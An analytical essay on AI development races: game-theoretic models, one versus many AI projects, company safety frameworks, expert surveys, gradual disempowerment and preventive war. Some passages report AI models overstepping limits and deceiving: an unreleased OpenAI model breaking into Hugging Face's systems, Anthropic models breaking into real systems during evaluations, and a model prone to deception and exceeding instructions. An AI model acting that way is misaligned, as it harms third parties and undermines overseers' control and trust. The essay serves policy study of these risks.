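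This result depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, Gan's formulas give a chance of catastrophe of about 4% for a lone lab and 6% for three labs under a common rule. The single project would then be safer by about 2 percentage points, a small difference compared with the 69 points between racing and a common rule.

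The low figure also requires a very long delay. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, it cannot lower the chance of catastrophe below 47%. The same minimum would apply to a single project that could not wait longer than a year, for example because a foreign rival was about to catch up.

### How much the calibration can support

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario suggested by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from evidence about AI. The scenario also specified three companies and an 18-month period. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, then chose κ to produce that result. The model is therefore not evidence that labs would race this hard, but it can be used to calculate how much a head start would have to be worth if they did.

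Gan also worked through a less dangerous case, in which three labs racing at full speed have a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule lowers that to 3.8%, so racing adds 21 points instead of 69. Median estimates of the chance of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, but Gan expects estimates that assume a full-speed race to be higher. If even full-speed development has only a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing can't add more than 10 points.

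The gains from delay also depend on safety research progressing in the meantime. If safety knowledge didn't grow, each extra month would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's calibration neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much progress to expect. Those who think researchers have to study the most capable systems to learn much would expect less from a long pause before such systems exist.

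The estimate also depends on several simplifying assumptions. Each lab picks one pace and keeps to it, so labs can't watch each other and respond, and the danger ends when the period does. The labs count only their own losses from a catastrophe, so a common rule that suits them may still allow a pace that is too fast for everyone else. When the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50%.

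Labs would respond to more safety research by racing faster, which would offset part of the benefit. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%, which is all that remained. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. Faster racing would also offset roughly 26% to 34% of the gain from making safety research more productive.

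### Slowing the race without merging the labs

In Gan's model, one responsible lab cannot achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their spending on capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, and this drop is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. In their model, competitors slow down when one firm convincingly promises to move more carefully, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large compared with what each lab will have anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's baseline case is exactly on the boundary between the two, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one lab.

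Open source does much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would work from the same frontier. None could get ahead, so the contest for the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would also change the arrival date and the danger for all labs at once. Each lab would then weigh the whole danger against its own impatience, as a lone lab does, and the industry would slow to the pace of the common rule.

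This conclusion is surprising, since open source spreads control over AI more widely than any other arrangement. But Gan treats open source as an ideal case. Real releases come late and labs keep some work private, which would bring back part of the reason to race. The model also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals, and the danger that someone would use a powerful open system to do deliberate harm.

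Labs could also agree to share the gains from winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each firm promises to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and the promise takes effect only if all the competitors sign. Losing the race is then less bad for a firm, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the loser also cares about.

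Suppose the enmity between firms is 1, the winner gives away half its profits, and firms regard a donation as 20% as bad as a disaster. The agreement lowers the effective enmity from 1 to about 0.56. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.54, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 46%. If the winner gave away everything, it would choose full safety. Bova and colleagues find that firms often do better by joining such an agreement, especially when the race is dangerous. However, they acknowledge that a firm with vast new power might not keep its promise.

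### Whether rivals can hold back together

Firms in a real race can watch their rivals and adjust their pace, which might let them slow down without a government or a contract. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model of two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the technology of a firm that races. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, the danger rises or stays level as that firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever.

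Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. The steady rate of safety progress is g, where 1 is racing speed. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race on from the safety limit:

| Effective hazard | What firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | They race, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps both firms at the safety limit |
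| Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α | They may either race or pace each other |
| Above (1−g)α | They can pace each other, and racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium |

Pacing means both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. A firm that is ahead waits for the other to catch up.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. If both firms start at the safety limit and pace each other, each gets a payoff of 0.40, compared with about 0.34 if both race. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced too, so both can end up racing even though they would prefer to pace each other.

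Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its newest systems until it releases them can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of hazard, pacing may then survive only if the delay before release is short enough.

Transparency therefore makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while in the model by Armstrong and colleagues more information often made it more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back as long as their rivals do and race if one cheats. Real AI companies can do this to some extent, because they release new systems every few months, but the last steps of a race might happen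 too quickly for anyone to respond.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies those last steps and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, two countries can each deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays the cost of deployment and, if the AI is safe, takes most or all of the prize. If it isn't safe, both countries suffer the same catastrophe.

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, ruin costs each country 100, and the loser gets no part of the prize. A country that deploys first expects half the prize, minus 50 for the chance of ruin and 10 for deployment. A country that comes second expects to lose 50. Since both face the same expected loss from ruin, being first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 20. But deploying first is profitable in expectation only if the prize is worth more than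 120. If the prize is worth between 20 and 120, each country deploys even though it expects a loss.

Tan calls this range the suicide region. A worse catastrophe widens it without deterring the countries. If ruin meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, they would still deploy for any prize above 20, but they would now expect a loss for any prize up to 1,020.

The trap gets worse if a country thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, because fear of a catastrophe then gives it a reason to hurry. In the example with a ruin of 100, a country that puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 45% would deploy first for any prize above 10.

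Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model but deters no one in Tan's. Tan compares being first with being second, and in both cases somebody deploys the AI with the same chance of ruin. Fudenberg and Koh also allow for both sides waiting. If each country is sure that the other is about to deploy, waiting can't prevent the ruin, and Tan's reasoning applies. But if each can see that the other is holding back, the size of the catastrophe is a good reason to keep holding back. Tan acknowledges the contrast with an earlier model of countries that have not yet started to race, in which restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the gain from being first.

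Tan also proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, if the second country received about 45% of the prize, neither would deploy until the prize was large enough to justify the danger to both. A country could also post a deposit that it would lose if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from ruin, which nobody could afford. A smaller deposit would still make uncertified deployment less tempting.

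### One bad AI or one good one

The race models are mostly about speed, but the number of AIs could matter even if nobody hurried. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals people intended it to have. Suppose ten projects each build a superintelligence, and each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, ten projects would be much more dangerous than one.

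Now suppose alignment is hard and each AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one of the ten is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one aligned AI could protect everybody, ten projects would be much safer than one.

It would be a mistake to conclude that optimists about alignment should want one project and pessimists should want many. The two calculations also differ in what it takes for humanity to be safe, and this matters more than the odds:

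| What humanity needs | One AI, 90% chance | Ten AIs, 90% each | One AI, 10% chance | Ten AIs, 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI aligned | 90% | 35% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| At least half aligned | 90% | Over 99.9% | 10% | 0.2% |
| At least one aligned | 90% | Almost 100% | 10% | 65% |

Whatever the chance that each AI is aligned, one project is safer than ten if every AI has to be aligned, and ten are safer if one aligned AI is enough. That chance matters only when humanity needs something in between, such as half of the AIs to be aligned. Ten projects are then safer if alignment is likely and less safe if it is unlikely.

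The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for many AIs in a draft about the "polarity problem," the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. Humanity would then have a 10% chance of a good outcome with one superintelligence, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side. They think people would be more likely to survive with many AIs, because aligned AIs could speak up for them and small states often gain influence by joining coalitions.

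Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument works only if the aligned tenth of AIs is strong enough to protect people from the rest. If humanity needed half of the AIs on its side, a large population would almost certainly fail, and the 10% chance with a single AI would be better. Their preference for many AIs is tentative, because they accept that AIs might fight each other for a long time and that humans could die as bystanders. They concede that if such conflict were likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer.

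Whether one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending. A misaligned AI that could spread a deadly engineered virus might do irreparable harm before any aligned AI could respond. If aligned AIs could detect and stop such attacks early, a few of them might protect everyone. Computer security gives mixed evidence. When both sides spend little, attackers have the advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw and the defender has to find and fix that same flaw. A defender who spends enough to fix nearly all the flaws can gain the advantage.

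Several AIs may also become one, if the first defeats the others. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AI defeats the second if its attack takes less time than the sum of the second AI's lag and the time it needs to prepare a defense. For example, if the second AI needs 3 days to prepare, it can't stop a 6-day attack when it is 60 days behind, but it survives a 30-day attack when it is 15 days behind. When the first AI wins this way, the outcome depends on whether that AI is aligned, however many projects started, and a race gives an advantage to the project that skips the most precautions.

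All these figures assume that the ten AIs succeed or fail independently. But projects use similar training methods, copy one another's ideas and hire one another's staff, so a flaw that ruins one AI could easily ruin the rest. If all ten were certain to share the same fate, the odds would be the same as with one AI, 90% in the first example and 10% in the second. If there were a 50% chance that they shared the same fate and a 50% chance that they were independent, the chance that all ten were aligned would be about 62% in the first example, instead of 35%, and the chance that at least one was aligned would be about 38% in the second, instead of 65%. Correlation therefore weakens both the argument for one project and the argument for many.

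A single project would probably also build a series of increasingly capable AIs, any of which could be misaligned. If it built five, each with an independent 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all five were aligned would be 59%. A single project's advantage is that it can stop after an alarming result without worrying that a rival will overtake it.

Racing also lowers each AI's chance of being aligned. Suppose that chance falls from 90% to 70%. The chance that all ten AIs are aligned then falls from 35% to about 3%, while the chance that at least one is aligned stays above 99.99%. People who think one misaligned AI could ruin everything therefore have a strong reason to fear a race among many projects, while those who think one aligned AI could protect everybody have much less reason to fear it, unless the race makes all the AIs fail together.

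## Check how far competition wears down safety and human influence

The models of AI races predict that a company with close rivals will take fewer precautions than it would alone. Several AI companies have competed closely for years, so we can compare that prediction with what they did in 2025 and 2026. Their conduct is evidence about the next few years at most. Some writers worry that decades or centuries of competition would eliminate whatever doesn't help its owner compete, including human control and much of what makes life worth living.

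### What the companies promise if a rival is careless

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, each publish a safety framework that lists the AI abilities the company considers most dangerous and the safeguards it plans for them. Both companies now make some of these safeguards depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI announced with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

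If every developer followed this rule, none could loosen its requirements first, because each would have to wait for a rival to fall below its own level. But if one developer ignored the rule, all the others could loosen their requirements to just above its level, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone.

How far safeguards could drop depends on the danger. If the worry is that someone will use AI to make a weapon, an attacker will choose the least protected system, so loosening the safeguards on a second one adds little harm. If the worry is loss of control, each company's AI is a separate hazard, and one company's carelessness doesn't make it any safer for another to be careless. In that case, a company that took OpenAI's condition about overall risk seriously could hardly loosen anything.

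Anthropic went further in February 2026 and withdrew the public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces this with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

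Anthropic kept three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
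| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table includes no promise for the case in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. For situations the promises don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. In terms of Gan's model, Anthropic promises to act like a lone lab when it is far ahead and like a lab under a common rule when everyone else is careful, but it leaves itself free to race against a close competitor that is less careful.

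This is the clearest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, since the company gives it as the reason. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. But a company might blame competition even if it weren't the main cause, because that sounds better than saying a pause would cost too much money. A company without rivals would lose money by pausing too. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the change but isn't wrong, and reports that many outside observers consider the promise broken.

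Anthropic also says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so no particular rival forced the change. The change weakens Anthropic's commitments, but it doesn't yet show that its safeguards have weakened in practice. Anthropic still plans to maintain or strengthen its protections against people who try to make biological or chemical weapons with its models, and it now publishes regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review. If Anthropic later gained a clear lead and didn't slow down as promised, competition could not have been the only obstacle to slowing down.

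### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 points the other way. That summer, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also concluded that another system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI paused two weeks of training, kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, and stopped many research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

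OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after judging in *Path to Astra* that the model needed stronger safeguards than any earlier one. At the end of that month it cancelled the successor it had planned for October, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that GPT-6.1 had done badly on alignment tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

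OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra refutes the strongest form of the race argument, that competition leaves companies no choice but to release their models. It can't show that competition does no harm, because without rivals OpenAI might also have waited longer before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

Caution may not have been OpenAI's only motive. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did, and another incident so soon after the Hugging Face breach would have been embarrassing. OpenAI could also cancel the upgrade without losing its place in the market, because GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier. That fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team in a comfortable position gives up less safety.

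Cancelling a release doesn't prevent harm during training and testing, which is when the Hugging Face breach happened. The August pause is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI interrupted training itself and later said the decision hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But two weeks is a small fraction of the delay needed in the race models. In Gan's main case, the dangerous period lasted 51 months longer under a common rule than in a three-way race.

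The breach also affected a competitor. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. This supports Fudenberg and Koh's claim that visible danger makes restraint easier. It is less reassuring about a danger that appears without an earlier, smaller accident. Jackson objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public, even if it decides well. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra, and another company with the same test results might have done so.

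### Cooperation that costs little

Rival companies also help one another with safety. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results.

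These examples show that competitors can cooperate, but they are weak evidence against racing. Publishing a safety method gives rivals little that would help them win customers, and the companies tested models already on sale, so neither had to delay anything. In the race models, a catastrophe at one lab hurts every lab, so even a selfish company gains when its rivals become safer. It can share safety research and still race just as hard to build more capable systems.

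Companies in the same race also differ a lot, which competition alone can't explain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave seven companies in 2025 for their preparation against extreme risks. Anthropic came first with a D (1.0 points), Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.23, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek scored 0. The low grades fit the race models, but the spread suggests that a company's leaders, and perhaps its government, matter too. Besides races, the paper lists corporate indifference and accidents among the things that make every AI risk worse, and a single project could suffer from both.

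### What 272 experts expect from competition

We can't infer from company conduct how often competition will end badly, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

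The experts rated 24 risks, though each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody added new safeguards, and once assuming that companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

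The risk called "competitive dynamics" covers companies or states that race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
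| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Practical safeguards lowered the estimate for competition by about 10 percentage points and the estimate for power centralization by about 7. The experts apparently thought that ordinary measures, well short of merging the companies, would remove more than half the danger from competition. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk may fall further simply because it started higher, but competition started lower, so that can't explain this difference. However, different groups of experts rated the two risks, and the uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 12% to 22% for competition and 12% to 25% for power centralization.

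The figures can't be used directly to compare one project with many. Humanity would recover from a disaster that killed a million people, so most of these catastrophes would not be catastrophes in the sense used here. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and their skill at forecasting is unknown. The risks also overlap, because a race could cause an accident that an expert had counted under dangerous capabilities. The estimate for "power centralization" includes cases where a few companies take most of the benefits, so it doesn't measure the danger from a single project.

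The experts assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to developers and governments. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition may weaken both, because companies under pressure also have a reason to lobby for looser regulation. A common rule meant to control competition therefore also has to withstand it.

### How selection could remove what people value

Suppose companies and countries avoid any sudden disaster and keep competing. Bostrom considered where this might lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He suggested that traits such as the enjoyment of music, jokes and play may have spread because they once helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. Among minds that can copy and redesign themselves, these traits might waste resources.

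Bostrom described two bleak outcomes. In one, human minds running on computers replace more and more of their parts with efficient specialized programs, until a productive civilization contains no one who is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but do only repetitive work, because those that never rest or play have displaced the others.

A small difference in growth can produce this result. Suppose one group reinvests everything it makes and grows by 3% a year, while another spends some of its income on things it enjoys and grows by 2%. Even if the first group starts with only 1% of the world's resources, it will own half of them after about 470 years and more than 99% after a thousand. If AI raised the growth rates to 30% and 20%, the first group would own half after about 57 years.

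Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing pure growth and subsidizing the activities that make life worthwhile. But a country that did this alone would shrink relative to the others. He concluded that, if competition favored such a future, only a singleton could avoid it.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this possibility an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, and the larger farming societies gradually took over the land. Most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice.

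Modern life seems to contradict the argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers a competitive disadvantage, and some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously helping anyone compete. He replies that competition may be unusually weak today because people have far more wealth than they need to survive and technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to win out. Competition might regain its force if growth and invention slowed.

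Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad. Evolution has already produced much that people value, but he sees no reason to expect the most competitive future to be the best one. Even a future that is better than nothing could therefore be enormously worse than the best one.

### Government, agreement or defense

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each let humanity escape an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are competitive but harmful. Independent powers could agree not to use them and enforce the agreement among themselves. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors. Isolated hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands had this protection until ships could reach them.

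He assumes that humanity can't avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent. The probability of such a future, provided that humanity survives and keeps control of its AIs, is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defense, given neither)

Assadi gives no figures, but if these probabilities were 70%, 60% and 70%, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 29%. To bring this minimum below 5%, we would have to be very confident of at least one way out or fairly confident of all three. Lowering the last probability from 70% to 10% would be enough, as would lowering all three to 36%.

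Assadi sees a world government as only one way out. He gives two examples of cooperation without one. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s by drawing lots for fishing spots, rotating through them and policing the system themselves. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Agreements between rivals are harder when they affect who will be stronger later. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40, but the first country, now stronger, might later demand more. Countries could reduce the problem by depositing money they would lose if they broke the agreement, or by jointly building robots to enforce it.

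Joint machines would also require each side to trust that the other hadn't tampered with them. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write code that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly accepting fake warheads. The winning program did this by changing how much of the data it analyzed.

The line between a world government and a binding agreement is also blurry. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States counted as one state or many in the 1780s, before its present constitution. Bostrom's definition of a singleton might cover a permanent alliance that could enforce its decisions on everyone. His evolutionary argument supports some form of lasting global coordination, but it doesn't support putting one organization in charge of building AI.

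Permanence is the strongest reason to prefer a singleton over a treaty. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing each century would probably end within 7,000 years, and competition could then resume. A singleton might last much longer, whether it is good or bad. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate indefinitely because it would have no competitors to fall behind. Assadi recommends great caution about promoting a world government and suggests that agreements may be more promising.

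The argument is also a weak reason to create a singleton soon. If competition takes centuries to do serious damage, people can look for better ways to coordinate in the meantime. The argument becomes more urgent if AI shortens those centuries to decades, or if competition changes what people and AIs want. In the second case, Assadi notes, competition would already have shaped the values of those who eventually took control of the future.

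### Losing influence one decision at a time

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of the future well before evolution had changed anyone's values. Saeri and colleagues summarize the argument this way: power is spread as widely as it is today partly because economies, states and cultures need human labor, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and voters can remove a government. AI could weaken these checks by replacing people in each role.

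Competition can wear down human influence even if no AI rebels. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. A government that can tax automated companies and rely on automated police has less reason to care what its citizens think. Each decision to hand over more work can be sensible on its own, but together they gradually leave people less able to change course, and those who benefit can use their wealth to block reform.

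Competition speeds up the replacement of people with AI, but ending competition wouldn't necessarily stop it. A single world government could also replace its workers, soldiers and officials with AI, and dissatisfied people would have no rival country to move to. A singleton would therefore remove the competitive pressure to automate, but also one of the remaining checks on those who control the AI. It would protect human influence only if its rules required it to, for instance by reserving certain decisions for elected people and giving everyone a share of the income from AI.

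Separate countries could adopt the same rules. Whether they would need a binding agreement depends on how much the rules slow growth. If keeping people in charge slowed a country's growth only slightly, the country could probably act alone for a long time, as countries do when they restrict nuclear power. If it cut growth from something like 30% to 20% a year, a country that acted alone would have an economy about half the size of its rival's after nine years, and it would need the rival to accept the same limits well before then.

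## Estimate the chance of war among several AI powers

A country that expects its rival's economy and army to outgrow its own can speed up its AI development, ask the rival to slow down, or attack while it still has a chance of winning. Long before AGI seemed near, political scientists explained why a state might attack even when a deal would leave both sides better off.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

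James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight even though war is so destructive that there should be some settlement both sides prefer. Suppose two states dispute land and influence worth 100 in total. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting itself. Each can expect 30 from war, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30.

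Suppose one state is about to finish an AI that would cut its rival's chance of winning to 10%. If later settlements reflect the new odds, the rival will end up with about 10, so it does better to fight now and expect 30. The stronger state would rather promise its rival 40 than fight, but nothing could enforce that promise once the AI was ready. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

With these figures, the weaker state attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 30%, because a smaller decline would hurt it less than the war would. If the war would do it 50 or more in damage, it gains nothing by attacking, however far it expects its chance of winning to fall. A preventive war is therefore attractive only if AI shifts power a lot and the attacker thinks it can limit the war's damage to itself.

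Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see reasons to doubt that AI would provoke one. Leaders who have never dealt with superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race could also turn a crisis there into war.

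Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much to the chance of war as what AI can do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. Drawing on RAND's research, Clark (2025) suggests in *Import AI 430* that if leaders' belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, telling them how powerful it may become could also raise the risk.

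### Misjudged strength and shorter decisions

Two states can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose each state in the example thinks it has a 75% chance of winning. Each then expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them 55.

AI could make such disagreements more common. Rendall and colleagues observe that analysts can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Fearon thinks hacking could partly offset this effect. If both sides suspect that their weapons have been hacked, neither can be confident that a complicated attack would work, so starting a war is less tempting. AI could also provide better information and help monitor arms agreements.

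A war could also start before anyone has decided to fight. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls this a "flash war," after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other so quickly that they would do great harm before people understood what was happening, and a hotline between leaders might be too slow to help.

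Countries would have a reason to automate anyway, because whichever side waited for human approval could lose. Rendall and colleagues think weaker states might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent. AI might decide more calmly than frightened people, but it can miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary might trick it.

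### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons have kept great powers from attacking each other because each could survive a first strike and still destroy the other's cities. AI might end this protection by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or by making missile defense nearly perfect.

In a chapter for Perry World House, Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate a disarming strike's chance of success with much confidence. The strike would have to succeed against submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at the same moment, and it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could also hide submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow them.

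Missile defense faces a similar problem, because nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. A state that feared its rival would build a perfect defense could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the rival's territory before it was finished. Russia's worries about American missile defense have already contributed to its work on a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth counts against nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but it can't safely invade. A confrontation between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

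If Fearon is right, a preventive war over AI makes little sense. A country that falls behind can still protect most of what it has with its nuclear weapons, but it could lose its cities by attacking its rival. Rendall and colleagues reply that he discounts superintelligence partly because nobody can yet conceive of what it would do, and that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. Fearon accepts that states might respond with a dangerous arms race if their deterrents were threatened.

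### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a national AI project usually say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this claim for the sake of argument and consider what follows from it. If superintelligence gives its owner decisive military power, each rival has reason to see the project as a threat to its existence. A rival might risk a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, expecting that the United States would not respond with full nuclear war.

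Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such an attack:

| Way to avoid an attack | Problem |
|---|---|
| Rivals don't realize what superintelligence could do | They wouldn't be racing either, so there would be no need to beat them |
| The project stays secret | Its energy use, construction and supply chains would be hard to hide |
| Rivals think they can win the race themselves | The race would have to be very close, leaving no lead to spend on safety |

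The project can't build a lasting lead if rivals can steal its work, and the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy. But preventing theft would give rivals more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, which would make a single strike more effective.

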